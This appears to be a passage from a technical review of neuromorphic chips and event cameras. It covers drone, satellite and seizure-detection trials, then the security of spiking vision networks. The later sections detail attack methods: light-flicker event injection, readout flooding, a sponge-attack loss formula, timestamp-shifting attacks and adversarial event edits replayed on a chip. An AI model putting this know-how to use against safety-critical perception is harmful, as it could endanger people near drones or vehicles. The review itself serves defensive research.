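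Jiang and colleagues also compared spiking and conventional versions in simulation, where both reached the target in at least 45 of 48 flights at every speed tested. The spiking version succeeded in all 48 flights at a top speed of 2 metres per second, but in 45 at 0.5. Their explanation is that distant obstacles trigger few events when the drone moves slowly, so it starts to avoid them late. A difference of three flights could be chance, but the mechanism follows from how the sensor works. Drivers and pilots usually slow down when they are unsure what is ahead, and this effect would undermine that precaution.

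The paper gives weak evidence for its estimate that the spiking perception network needs a fifth of the energy of its conventional counterpart. The two versions performed almost the same number of operations, 563.02 million and 563.18 million. The whole saving comes from assuming that an addition uses 0.9 picojoules and a multiplication with an addition uses 4.6. Oh and Lee found this counting method unreliable. The result for the navigation network is better evidence because Jiang and colleagues measured it on hardware. Excluding idle power, Loihi used 0.81 millijoules per inference and the Jetson used 3.02 in its power-saving mode.

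Spiking networks can also control flight without a neuromorphic chip. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2026) describes a butterfly-like robot that weighs less than 30 grams and runs a spiking network on an ESP32, a cheap and common microcontroller. The network estimated the robot's orientation and controlled it in free flight, using less time and energy than conventional networks on the same microcontroller. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, reports that another spiking network stabilised a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, while running on a general-purpose processor at 500 updates a second. The review still calls neuromorphic flight control "an emerging technology rather than a standard tool". For very small networks like these, a designer may get much of the benefit without a neuromorphic chip.

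### Gestures and intruding drones

In 2017, Amir and colleagues presented IBM's gesture recogniser, which connected an event camera directly to TrueNorth. *Temporal-Spatial Processing of Event Camera Data via Delay-Loop Reservoir Neural Network* (2024) describes it as the first such system to run entirely on event-based hardware. TrueNorth identified the start of a gesture in 105 milliseconds using less than 200 milliwatts, and it classified 96.5 per cent of test gestures correctly. The system showed that an event camera and a spiking chip could work together on live input, but a misread gesture put nobody at risk. A road-safety system would need to respond faster, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.5 metres in 105 milliseconds.

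*Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (Eldeborg Lundin, Winzell and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that runs a spiking network on a neuromorphic chip connected to an event camera. Several of these units along a boundary would show when and where a drone crossed it. The paper reports that the system uses several orders of magnitude less energy than a reference version on an embedded GPU, little enough to run for more than a year on battery power. Brehove and colleagues' drone detector, which runs on five Loihi 2 chips, used only 17 per cent less energy than a Jetson, so the saving probably depends more on the size of the network and the choice of reference than on the task.

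Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues also examined what their network had learned. It most likely recognised drones by their shape rather than by the rapid flicker of their propellers, which an event camera should capture best. A shape-based detector may confuse drones with birds or miss drones of unfamiliar design, so field tests would need to include both.

### Cars and ground robots

*Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, published in Nature in 2024 by Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza, is the best-known work on event cameras for cars. It paired an event camera with an ordinary camera that takes 20 frames a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 0.7 metres in the 50 milliseconds between those frames, and the event camera lets the software detect a pedestrian who steps out during that time. Together, the cameras matched the latency of a camera taking 5,000 frames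 a second while producing only about as much data as one taking 45. The software ran on a GPU, did not use a spiking network, and analysed recorded driving without controlling a car. The result is good evidence for the sensor, but it does not show that a spiking network on a neuromorphic chip could do the same job.

The Loihi 2 experiments by Kasenbacher and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and by Brehove and colleagues are at an earlier stage, and neither group's network steered a vehicle.

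Neuromorphic chips have controlled small ground robots. Dupeyroux and colleagues mention one that navigated outdoors with TrueNorth on board. In another project, a wheeled research robot called Turtlebot 2 learned to navigate in simulation, then navigated in the real world using a network on Loihi. That network was 75 times more energy-efficient than one on a Jetson TX2. Mistakes on a slow indoor robot have mild consequences, and it can stop safely whenever its sensors fail, unlike a drone in the air or a car in traffic.

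### Satellites

NASA sent a first-generation Loihi into orbit in January 2022 on the small satellite TechEdSat-13. *BrainStack* (Murbach, Barszcz and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the team behind the experiment, describes it as the first reported flight of a neuromorphic processor in space. Loihi ran test programs for tasks such as radio communication and finding anomalies in spacecraft data. Nothing else on the mission depended on the results, so failure was an acceptable risk.

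In 15 tests over the first seven weeks, the task success rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. These figures include some tasks that ran on the ordinary host computer, which ran the only successful tasks in the first four tests. Loihi completed its first tasks in the eighth test, 11 days after launch.

The main cause was temperature. The satellite's interior stayed near 0°C, and Loihi did not work properly below 15°C, so it needed several minutes to warm itself up, which would be too long for a collision-avoidance sensor. Runs longer than 220 minutes overheated it and triggered an automatic shutdown. Both were known problems of that early hardware version. The team still judged the mission a success by its original goal of showing that Loihi could work in orbit.

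The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) launched a neuromorphic computing experiment on the satellite FalconSAT-X in November 2023. AFRL's *NEUROMORPHIC COMPUTING FOR SPACE* lists it as the first neuromorphic AI computing in space, although TechEdSat-13 had launched almost two years earlier. AFRL suggests that chips drawing about 100 milliwatts could let small satellites process data continuously. NASA plans to test Loihi 2 in orbit on TechEdSat-17, which had not launched by August 2026, according to Kulu's *TechEdSat-17 Spacecraft*.

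BrainChip's Akida has also reached orbit, but it probably produced no results there. *BrainChip's Neuromorphic Akida Goes Orbital as Optimus-1 Takes the ANT61 Brain Computer* reports that an Akida chip flew inside a computer on Optimus, an Australian satellite launched in March 2024. Cosmos' *Is satellite rideshare worth it?* reports that the satellite's operator spent weeks trying to establish communication and announced in May that it had lost contact. In October 2026, a BrainChip blog post republished in Design & Reuse's *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* still listed this launch under the heading "BrainChip in orbit". The launch provides no evidence of how well Akida works in space.

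Event cameras have flown separately from neuromorphic processors. AFRL's *FALCON NEURO* describes two event cameras on the International Space Station, one facing down and one facing forward. Cadets and faculty at the US Air Force Academy built the experiment to demonstrate the sensors in space.

### Seizure detection

Spiking networks suit brain signals because these signals unfold over time, and a wearable or implanted seizure detector has to run for long periods on a small battery. In *Real-time Sub-milliwatt Epilepsy Detection Implemented on a Spiking Neural Network Edge Inference*, Li, Zhao and Wang (2024) used a spiking network to distinguish seizures from the periods between them in electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network ran on Xylo, a digital spiking chip for signals that change over time, and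 used less than a milliwatt. Li and colleagues describe its output as a preliminary diagnosis and expect later use in wearable devices.

*Protonic Nickelate Device Networks for Spatiotemporal Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) tested a more experimental approach, based on devices in which protons move through a nickel compound. The researchers used a public database of recordings made with 23 electrodes per patient, turned each signal into spikes with a fixed threshold, and classified short clips as seizure or normal. They limited the input to the first one, two or three seconds, since an early warning gives more time to respond. With this limited input, accuracy reached 85 per cent at best, compared with 67 per cent when the system used only timing information and 58 per cent with no such processing.

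An accuracy of 85 per cent on selected clips would not be enough for an alarm. A day contains 28,800 three-second clips, nearly all of them normal even for someone with frequent seizures. If the detector mistook 15 per cent of normal clips for seizures, it would raise about 4,300 false alarms a day. A device could reduce this number by waiting for several positive clips in a row, but its warnings would come later. Useful trials would therefore measure false alarms per day and the delay before each true alarm, using continuous recordings from patients whose data were not used in training.

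### Laboratory demonstrations, field trials and products

The table compares the trials in which a neuromorphic chip controlled a free-flying drone or operated in space. A field trial here is a test in the kind of environment where a finished system would operate.

| Trial | Job of the neuromorphic chip | Effect of its output | Conventional support | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupeyroux and colleagues, 2020 | Choosing thrust | Controlled descent | Camera software; motion capture | Laboratory demonstration |
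| Paredes-Vallés and colleagues, 2023 | Estimating motion | Guided thrust and tilt | Onboard computer; autopilot; motion capture as failsafe | Laboratory demonstration |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Choosing the next point on the route | Guided the flight path | GPU for perception; camera for position | Laboratory demonstration with outdoor flights |
| Murbach and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Running test programs | None on the mission | Host computer; timed power-off | Field trial of the chip |

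Brehove and colleagues' test of the drone detector at a US Navy exercise also counts as a field trial, though the system only detected drones. IBM's gesture recogniser and the seizure detectors are laboratory demonstrations. Speck, Akida and Pulsar are products that customers can buy as chips or license as designs, but they are not finished safety systems.

None of the systems in this section is a certified safety function, but one may exist elsewhere. This section draws mainly on research papers and agency web pages, not on a search of medical-device registers, aviation approvals or carmakers' safety records, where a certified system would be most likely to appear.

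## What does event-driven sensing change for an attacker?

In the Delft landing tests, flickering lights greatly increased the event camera's output, while near-darkness cut it to almost nothing and made a landing fail. An attacker could create either condition without touching the drone. Bright lights and covered lenses defeat conventional cameras too, but changing the scene in front of an event camera also changes how much data the system has to carry, how long the network takes and how much energy it uses.

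### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can reach and wants. Security results mean little without one, because a system that withstands a stranger shining a torch at it may fail against a technician who can replace its software. But hardware studies often report noise or robustness without defining an attacker, according to the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026).

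A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute which input changes would have the most effect. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the hardware but not the weights.

Attackers differ in whether they need physical access to the device and whether they only observe (passive) or also interfere (active). With an event sensor, it also matters whether the attacker changes the light before it reaches the sensor or edits the events afterwards, because a lamp can produce only the events that the pixels' physics allows, while malicious driver software can add, delete or retime any event.

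An attacker may want to make the network's answers wrong or late, stop them altogether, drain the battery, or copy the weights. To drain the battery, the attacker needs the answers to stay correct so that nobody investigates. A single wrong or late answer at the right moment may be enough to cause a collision.

### Attack points from scene to decision

| Stage | What an attacker could do there | Access needed |
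|---|---|---|
| Scene | Flash a lamp or laser, or play a sound, to create events | Line of sight or earshot |
| Sensor | Cover the lens, change the pixel thresholds, cause electromagnetic interference | Proximity, or control of the settings |
| Readout link | Overload it, cut it, or alter the event messages | A bright scene, or the cable |
| Preprocessing | Alter the software that filters events and sorts them into time steps | The device's software |
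| Network | Plant hidden behaviour in training, or flip stored bits to lower the firing thresholds | Training data, or the chip's memory |
| Chip | Measure power use or timing, cause faults, add malicious circuits | The device or its supply chain |
| Decision | Delay the output, or trigger false alarms until someone switches the system off | The output link, or the scene |

An attacker without access to the device can still inject events by flashing ordinary lights in the scene. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) used a household flashlight and a red laser pointer, flashed at an event camera, to reproduce a pattern designed on a computer. The flashlight was 20 centimetres from the sensor, too close for most real attacks, but the laser produced the same pattern from various positions and distances. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (2025) reports high success rates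 for specially designed light pulses that its abstract calls undetectable.

More precise attacks need access further along the sensing pipeline. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that their most exact method adds and suppresses events at chosen pixels and moments, so the attacker must be able to modify the camera's output. They therefore also designed patches of events that an attacker might create with a light-emitting device in the camera's view.

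Some designs put the computation inside the sensor, which leaves less of a link between sensor and processor to tamper with. Ghosh and Ghosh (2025) surveyed the security of such designs and still list several threats: false signals aimed at the sensor, electromagnetic interference, deliberately caused faults and information leaks through timing.

### Timing and sparse input

The leaky neuron in the earlier worked example fired when spikes arrived at steps 1, 2 and 3, but not when they arrived at steps 1, 3 and 5. A monitor that counts events over those five steps would record three in both cases. An attacker can therefore change a network's output by changing when spikes arrive, without changing the monitor's count.

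*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in software on recorded event streams. The attack moves events to different moments within the same time window and keeps each event's pixel and sign. Any program that receives only the totals for each window therefore gets the same input as before. On the gesture dataset, moving at most 10 per cent of the events made a spiking network misclassify about 82 per cent of the samples it had classified correctly. The figure was about 99 per cent for a conventional recurrent network that also used fine timing, so the weakness comes from relying on timing rather than from spikes. To edit the timestamps, an attacker would need access to the link or the software behind it.

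An attack on an ordinary image can change the brightness of every pixel imperceptibly, but event data do not allow such small changes. Each position in an event stream, defined by its pixel, sign and time step, either holds an event or does not, so researchers measure an attack by the number of positions it changes. A sample from the gesture dataset, as Raptis and Stratigopoulos prepared it, has 47.5 million positions (128 by 128 pixels, two signs and 1,450 time steps), nearly all of them empty. An added event triggers computation that the network would otherwise not have done, and it travels along every connection from that input.

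Büchel and colleagues suggest that their network was naturally robust to isolated random events, but that events concentrated in a patch were far more effective. Attackers gain most from sparse input when they can choose where to add events.

### Flicker, event floods and readout saturation

The amount of data from an event camera rises with motion, flicker and clutter. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, says on its page *Fast Event-based Neuromorphic Camera and Electronics* that existing event cameras do not suit the department's uses, because military scenes are highly cluttered and dynamic. Holešovský, Škoviera and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras*, calculated that a complete frame takes less data than events once more than about 30 per cent of the pixels report a change. This is because one event takes about 27 bits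 on a small sensor, while one pixel in an ordinary frame takes 8. If every pixel reports one event, as when a light comes on, the events take up 3.4 times as much data as the frame.

Even without an attacker, a single lamp can produce most of an event camera's output. For *A Linear Comb Filter for Event Flicker Removal*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) filmed fast-moving balls and rackets with a fluorescent light in the background. The light filled less than 5 per cent of the image but produced about 84 per cent of the events. Their filter subtracts a delayed copy of the signal, which cancels anything that repeats at the chosen frequency. After filtering, about half the remaining events came from the moving objects. The filter must be tuned to the lamp's frequency and takes about 0.1 seconds to settle, so an attacker could probably weaken it by using an unexpected frequency or changing frequency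 often.

Flickering light can also trigger more events than the readout link can carry. The camera in *Frequency Cam* (Pfrommer, 2022) had 307,200 pixels and could send at most 50 million events a second, or about 163 per pixel. Older fluorescent lamps on a 50-hertz supply flicker 100 times a second. If every pixel sent one ON and one OFF event per flicker, the camera would produce about 61 million events a second, which is over the link's limit.

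Pfrommer measured the effect by lighting the whole sensor with a 64-hertz flicker and trying to recover that frequency from the centre pixel. This worked when only that pixel was active, worked less well when about a fifth of the sensor was active, and failed completely with the full sensor, because the other pixels were competing for the link. In a separate test, nine flickering LEDs activated only about 4 per cent of the pixels but used almost half the link's capacity.

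Some cameras discard events above a fixed rate so that the computer processing them can keep up, but an attacker can still hide real events by triggering many others. The camera in *On the Theory of Bias Tuning in Event Cameras* (2025) had a built-in limit of 20 million events a second. Suppose a pedestrian and the street produce 2 million events a second and a strobe adds 60 million. If the camera discards events without regard to their source, only about a third (20/62) of the pedestrian's events get through.

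Floods of events also distort timing. *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* (Lopes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) tested the IMX636, a current sensor with 720 rows of 1,280 pixels. When an LED switched on, the sensor output the first event in under 5 microseconds. But the sensor reads one row at a time, and it timestamps an event when the readout reaches it, not when the pixel detects the change. Transferring a row takes up to 460 nanoseconds, so a flash that activates every pixel would take about a third of a millisecond to read out (720 × 460 nanoseconds). An attacker with a bright lamp could therefore shift the timestamps of real events without access to the data, though with little control over the result.

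Even a few active pixels may cause longer delays on some cameras. *Demystifying event-based camera latency* (Sengupta and Burks, 2024) reports worst-case delays of more than one to two milliseconds when only 0.005 per cent of the pixels were active at once, which would be 50 pixels on a one-megapixel sensor. It also reports that the camera's settings could make the average delay ten times longer, so an attacker who can change those settings has another way to slow the system.

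Very fast flicker reduces the number of events instead of flooding the sensor with them. If the light pulses too quickly for the pixel to produce OFF events in time, its stored brightness stays high and later pulses trigger fewer events. Lopes and colleagues flickered an LED at about 191 kilohertz with a region of 12 rows active, and only 0.78 per cent of the monitored pixels were still responding at the end of the recording. People would see such a light as steady. An attacker might use it to make part of the sensor less sensitive, but the LED in the experiment pointed straight at the sensor, and a distant lamp might not have the same effect.

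Newer sensors have much faster links, and the review *Event Vision Sensor* (2025) gives a maximum of 4.6 billion events a second for the latest devices. A faster link would pass more of a flood of events on to the chip. Dense traffic there can saturate the connections between cores and delay or drop spikes, according to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025). This makes it hard to guarantee a response time. Büchel and colleagues saw a related effect on a physical chip, which failed to process all the events in one of their attack patches. The overload mostly defeated that attack, but it can also make a chip drop real events.

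### Quiet scene or dead sensor?

A cut cable on a conventional camera that sends 30 frames a second is detectable within about 33 milliseconds, because the next frame doesn't arrive. An event camera watching an empty corridor may give the network the same input as one with a cut cable or one whose thresholds someone has set too high.

A working sensor is rarely silent, because heat and leakage in its transistors trigger some events even when the brightness does not change. *Table tennis ball spin estimation with an event camera* (2024) measured these noise events on a static scene and raised the thresholds until the noise was acceptable. A monitor could treat the remaining noise as a sign that the sensor works. But developers usually try to remove it, and Wang and colleagues mention a hardware filter that removes 98 per cent of background noise along with 10 per cent of real events. The monitor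 would therefore have to receive the events before they are filtered.

An event camera with a covered lens may still produce noise events, so their presence does not prove that the view is clear. Pfrommer recorded such events in complete darkness with the pixels set for high speed. A small lamp blinking at a known rate at the edge of the view would test the lens, some of the pixels and the link together. It would detect a cut cable or a fully covered lens, but an attacker who controlled the driver software could replay an old recording of the blinking.

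### Sponge attacks

A sponge attack alters the input so that the network uses more energy or time but gives the same answer. The first such attacks targeted conventional networks. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, they increased the energy use and delay of some language networks about thirtyfold, partly by exploiting how the networks' workload depends on the text. Conventional image networks are harder targets because their workload hardly varies. Spiking networks lack this protection because each extra spike causes extra synaptic operations (SynOps).

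In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos published what they describe as the first sponge attacks on spiking networks that take events as input. They assumed a white-box attacker who can change the input but not the weights. The attack succeeds if the network performs many more synaptic operations (SynOps) but still gives the same answer in about the same number of steps.

The first version tailors the changes to each input. Software repeatedly adjusts the altered input x to make this quantity as small as possible:

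L = a · Σ max(0, T − Sₙ) + b / (z + ε) + c · Var(x₀ − x)

T is the number of time steps and Sₙ is the number of times neuron n fires. A neuron that fires 20 times in 300 steps adds 280 to the sum, so the first term pushes every neuron to fire at every step. In the second term, z is the number of spikes from the output neuron for the original answer. This term shrinks as z grows, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The third term is the variance of the difference between the original input x₀ and the altered one, and it discourages unnecessary changes. The weights a, b and c set the balance between the three terms.

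The second version of the attack uses the same pattern for every input. The attacker computes it in about a minute from ten training examples per class. Wherever the pattern has a mark, the attack removes the event if there is one and adds one if there isn't. Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested both versions in software on the full test sets of three datasets.

| | N-MNIST | Spiking Heidelberg Digits | IBM DVS Gesture |
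|---|---|---|---|
| **Tailored to each input** | | | |
| Increase in SynOps | 1.50 times | 1.61 times | 2.60 times |
| Answers unchanged | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Computing time per input | 4.6 s | 1.1 s | 241 s |
| **One fixed pattern** | | | |
| Increase in SynOps | 1.19 times | 1.24 times | 1.09 times |
| Answers unchanged | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | 8.0 | 10.35 | 5.6 |
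| Estimated extra energy per inference | 644 µJ | 14 µJ | 808 µJ |

The fixed pattern for spoken digits changes only 304 of 175,000 input positions. The 14 microjoules it adds correspond to roughly 590,000 extra synaptic operations (SynOps), or about 2,000 for each changed position.

The tailored attack is impractical against a live sensor. Altering a 1.45-second gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre GPU. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because computing changes to even the beginning of a recording requires the whole recording. Raptis and Stratigopoulos treat the attack as an upper bound on what a sponge attack can achieve.

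They consider the fixed pattern the realistic threat and suggest that an attacker could apply it through compromised driver software, stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view or a steady sound near a silicon cochlea. The software route matches their experiment. The physical routes are more doubtful because the pattern specifies exact pixels and time steps, starts when each recording starts, and removes events as well as adding them. A steady light triggers no events, and a flickering one would not be synchronised with the network's time windows. An attacker who controls the driver could do something worse than waste energy, such as removing a pedestrian from the sensor data.

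The fixed pattern also fails to preserve the answers, changing 27 per cent of them on spoken digits. In a safety-critical device, these changes would matter more than a 24 per cent rise in SynOps. The loss of accuracy might also reveal the attack.

According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, the only earlier attack of this type on the inputs of spiking networks was SpikeAttack, published in 2022. It makes small brightness changes to ordinary images, which the network converts into spikes. SpikeAttack raised the number of spikes by about 1.7 to 2.5 times and left more than about 95 per cent of the network's answers unchanged. The tailored event attack had a similar effect, raising the number of spikes by 1.80 to 2.46 times, but the inputs and networks differ too much for a direct comparison. SpikeAttack has to compute new changes for every image.

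### Battery drain and missed deadlines

On the gesture task, the fixed pattern adds 808 microjoules per inference. At one inference a second, this comes to

808 × 10⁻⁶ J × 86,400 ≈ 70 J a day

or about 7 watt-hours a year, roughly half the capacity of a typical phone battery. Since each recording lasts 1.45 seconds, a device that processed them one after another would lose only about 48 joules a day.

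These figures are SynOp estimates for the first Loihi. Raptis and Stratigopoulos acknowledge that the estimates leave out idle power and neuron updates, and they list measurements on the chip as future work. The extra 808 microjoules a second is an average of 0.8 milliwatts, while the spoken-digit measurements on Loihi 2 implied idle power of about 100 milliwatts. On a chip like that, the attack would raise total consumption by less than 1 per cent. The increase would be negligible in a car or a drone, where the motors use far more energy than the vision chip.

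Battery drain could matter in a wearable or implant with very low idle power, and replacing an implant's battery early can mean surgery. If synaptic operations (SynOps) accounted for all of the device's energy use, a 24 per cent increase in SynOps would reduce a five-year battery life to about four years. The loss would be smaller in practice because the sensor, radio and idle circuits also use energy.

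For drones and vehicles, delayed output is a more serious danger than a drained battery. In the fast-motion bench test of the Delft drone's vision network, a 37 per cent increase in processing time would have been enough to make the network fall behind the drone's controller. If processing time rose in proportion to SynOps, all three increases from the tailored attack would exceed this margin, but none from the fixed pattern would. The comparison is rough because it involves different networks, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos did not measure processing time in seconds.

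With the fixed pattern, the network took about 42 more one-millisecond time steps to settle on its final answer on N-MNIST and 12 more on gestures. On spoken digits, it settled slightly earlier.

An attacker who wanted to cause delay could also do better by targeting the busiest core rather than total SynOps. Loihi's cores wait for the busiest one, so concentrating events on the part of the image that one core handles could slow the whole chip with a fairly small rise in total activity. According to *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025), BrainChip's AKD1000 shares this weakness but Speck does not.

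The Delft system capped the number of events it passed to Loihi, which limited its exposure to flooding by making the worst-case workload easier to predict. But a strobe could trigger enough events to reach the cap and displace the ones the drone needs, so engineers would have to test both accuracy and speed under a flood of events.

### Monitoring spike counts

Raptis and Stratigopoulos propose monitoring the input for unusual patterns as future work. A simple version would count input events and the network's spikes, and raise an alarm when either count rose above or fell below its normal range. Counting adds little overhead, and an attack that doubled the number of spikes in a quiet room would stand out.

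Normal variation in the number of spikes limits how sensitive the alarm can be. The fixed gesture pattern raises that number by only 5 per cent, while a person walking past the camera could change it far more. Comparing spikes with input events would help somewhat, because a busy scene raises both, whereas a sponge attack is designed to produce as many spikes as possible from few changes to the input.

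A monitor that counts events also misses the timing attacks that Dipu and colleagues describe, unless it uses more than one set of time windows. With eight fine steps per window, a single count cannot detect seven-eighths of the possible changes. The attack's success rate against the spiking network was 75 per cent when it had to stay hidden from one set of windows, 62 per cent with two sets and 37 per cent with three. Randomly placed windows also exposed changes that the original windows had hidden.

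The device also needs a safe response to an alarm. A ground robot can stop, but a drone in the air needs another sensor to take over. If the device only switches off the event camera, an attacker with a strobe can trigger that shutdown at will.

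## Can altered events make the network give a wrong answer?

In software, an attacker who knows the network and can edit the event stream can make the network misclassify almost any recording by changing a few hundred events. Most of these attacks still worked when researchers replayed them on a neuromorphic chip. Fooling the system without access to its data is harder. The best-documented example is printed clothing that hid people from an event-camera detector, but that detector used a conventional network, not a spiking one.

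An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to cause a wrong answer. In the sponge attacks described earlier, the attacker instead tries to keep the answer the same.

### From pixel values to events

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. It computes how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. It limits the total change to each pixel so that the picture still looks the same to a person.

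Such small steps fail on event data, where each position holds either an event (1) or none (0). A step of 0.1 turns an empty position into 0.1, which rounds back to 0, so the input doesn't change. The network's own spikes cause a similar problem. When an input is close to the boundary between two answers, a tiny change may not add a single output spike, so the software can't measure whether the change helped.

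The time dimension also makes the search for effective changes much larger. An N-MNIST recording cut into 60 time steps has 138,720 positions (60 steps × 34 × 34 pixels × 2 signs), 120 times the number of pixels in a single 34 × 34 image. Methods that test changes one by one quickly become too slow.

The usual measure of changes to event data is the number of changed positions. Adding or removing an event counts as one change, but moving an event counts as two, even though the number of events stays the same. For attacks that only move events, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, therefore use three other measures: the number of events moved, the largest shift and the sum of all shifts. If an attacker moves one event from step 5 to step 6 and another from step 9 to step 12, these measures are 2, 3 and 4.

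The percentage of positions changed can make an attack look smaller than it is, because nearly all positions in an event recording are empty. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun and colleagues, 2025) reports an 82 per cent success rate after modifying 0.24 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of the CIFAR-10 images. The share of events that changed could be far larger. In a chip test by Büchel and colleagues, the median successful attack changed the number of events in a 0.2-second gesture recording by 903. That is about 0.03 per cent of the recording's 3.3 million positions but 9.3 per cent of its events, and the percentage of events matters more for a monitor that counts them.

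### Attacks tailored to one recording

Büchel and colleagues adapted two image attacks. Their version of PGD keeps a second copy of the input with fractional values. The network receives the rounded input, but PGD adds each small step to the fractional copy, so the steps can add up until a position flips. The software then ranks the positions by how far PGD pushed them and flips them in that order until the network's answer changes.

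The other attack, SparseFool, treats the boundary between two answers as flat near the current input. It finds the closest point on that boundary, then tries to cross it by changing few positions. Real boundaries are curved, so the attack repeats the process from each new point. Büchel and colleagues rounded the result after each repetition and set a minimum step size so that a step would be large enough to change the network's spikes. The journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, calls the adapted attack SpikeFool. It reports that without the minimum step the attack succeeded on only 12.9 per cent of 100 N-MNIST recordings.

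| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Median positions changed | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, PGD | 48.6% | undefined (most attempts failed) | 72.6 s |
| N-MNIST, SparseFool | 99.8% | 254 | 30.2 s |
| N-MNIST, SparseFool with a larger minimum step | 99.9% | 268 | 13.1 s |
| IBM DVS Gesture, SparseFool set for fewest changes | 97.7% | 116 | 3.0 s |
| IBM DVS Gesture, SparseFool set for highest success | 100% | 310 | 2.8 s |

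These rates count only recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack. The N-MNIST network was only about 85 per cent accurate on unaltered recordings, whereas Iyer and colleagues reached 99 per cent with a conventional network. Fooling a more accurate network might have required larger changes.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in a paper that came before their work on sponge attacks, also present an attack tailored to each recording. Like the attacks of Büchel and colleagues, it uses gradients.

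Tailored attacks are hard to use on a live sensor for two reasons. First, they are slow. SparseFool took almost three seconds to alter a gesture recording that lasts a fifth of a second. *Timestep compressed attack on spiking neural networks through timestep level backpropagation* (2026) calls existing gradient attacks infeasible for practical real-time use because of this delay and proposes a faster method. Second, Büchel and colleagues also found that SparseFool tends to add events at the beginning of a recording, especially on N-MNIST, and a camera that runs continuously has no such beginning.

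### Moving events without adding any

Yu and colleagues change only the timing of events. Their software gives each event a set of probabilities for moving to other time steps. It adjusts these probabilities to increase the network's error and, in each round, converts them into a definite schedule. The attack does not add or remove events, and two events from the same pixel with the same sign cannot move to the same time step. On the gesture dataset, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time while moving fewer than 2 per cent of the events. Networks that received the number of events in each time step resisted the attack better than networks that received only whether any events had occurred.

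Yu and colleagues argue that such changes are realistic because event cameras have timing errors anyway. Results from Dipu and colleagues weaken that argument. They ran the same attack with a limit on how many events moved but not on how far they moved. In one run, only 7 per cent of the gesture samples were both misclassified and altered by an average shift of 200 milliseconds or less. For the attack they designed themselves, the figure was 52 per cent. The sensor that Lopes and colleagues tested takes about a third of a millisecond to read out a full flash, so a shift of 200 milliseconds is far larger than ordinary sensor error.

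Random timing errors also do far less harm than chosen ones. When Dipu and colleagues applied the same shifts to randomly selected events, the conventional recurrent network's error rate fell from 98.7 to 2.2 per cent. The spiking networks in the study differed widely in how often the attack fooled them. The 82 per cent success rate given earlier was for a small convolutional network, and the same attack fooled a deeper residual network only 34 per cent of the time. When each event could move by just one fine time step, the rates were 35 and 17 per cent.

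Attacks that add events may be easier to catch. *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yao, Zhao and Gu, 2025) describes an attack that works on the raw list of events instead of a grid of time steps. It concentrates on positions suggested by mixing the recording with data from the class the attacker wants the network to report. Dipu and colleagues tested a detector on this attack and four others, using the gesture dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.93 against this attack and little better than guessing against the other four.

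All these attacks require white-box knowledge of the network and access to the event stream. Dipu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a physical version.

### How much survives on a chip

Most studies of these attacks do not use neuromorphic hardware. A chip rounds the weights, processes events in continuous time and may drop some when overloaded, and any of these could make a finely tuned attack fail.

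Büchel and colleagues, several of whom worked for SynSense, tested this on the company's Speck2b prototype, which has 327,000 neurons. They computed each attack on an ordinary computer and added its new events to the original recording, but kept the few events that the attack would have removed. A separate control chip then fed the events to Speck2b at the right times. The experiment used stored recordings rather than Speck2b's built-in camera.

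A simulated network correctly classified 833 of 1,000 gesture recordings, and an attack that altered the events made it misclassify 777 of those 833. On a neuromorphic chip, 663 of the 777 altered recordings produced a wrong answer.

The journal version reports this as a drop from 93.28 per cent in simulation to 88.05 per cent on the chip, but the two percentages have different denominators. The first is 777 out of 833, and the second is 663 out of 753, the number of unaltered recordings that the chip classified correctly. Out of 833 in both cases, success fell from 93 to 80 per cent, so about one in seven attacks that worked in simulation failed on the chip. The true loss could be slightly larger, because the chip misclassified 24 of the recordings even without an attack, and some of those may be counted among the 663 successes.

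Büchel and colleagues suggest that the loss came from rounded weights, dropped events and the conversion from time steps back to exact times. None of these is a dependable defence, and an attacker with a chip could probably reduce the loss by searching for attacks on the hardware itself. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) reports a similar experiment on an analog chip that computes inside its memory and does not use spikes. Attacks generated using the chip were more effective against it than attacks generated using its software model. Speck is sold in a development kit, so an attacker could buy one to test attacks on.

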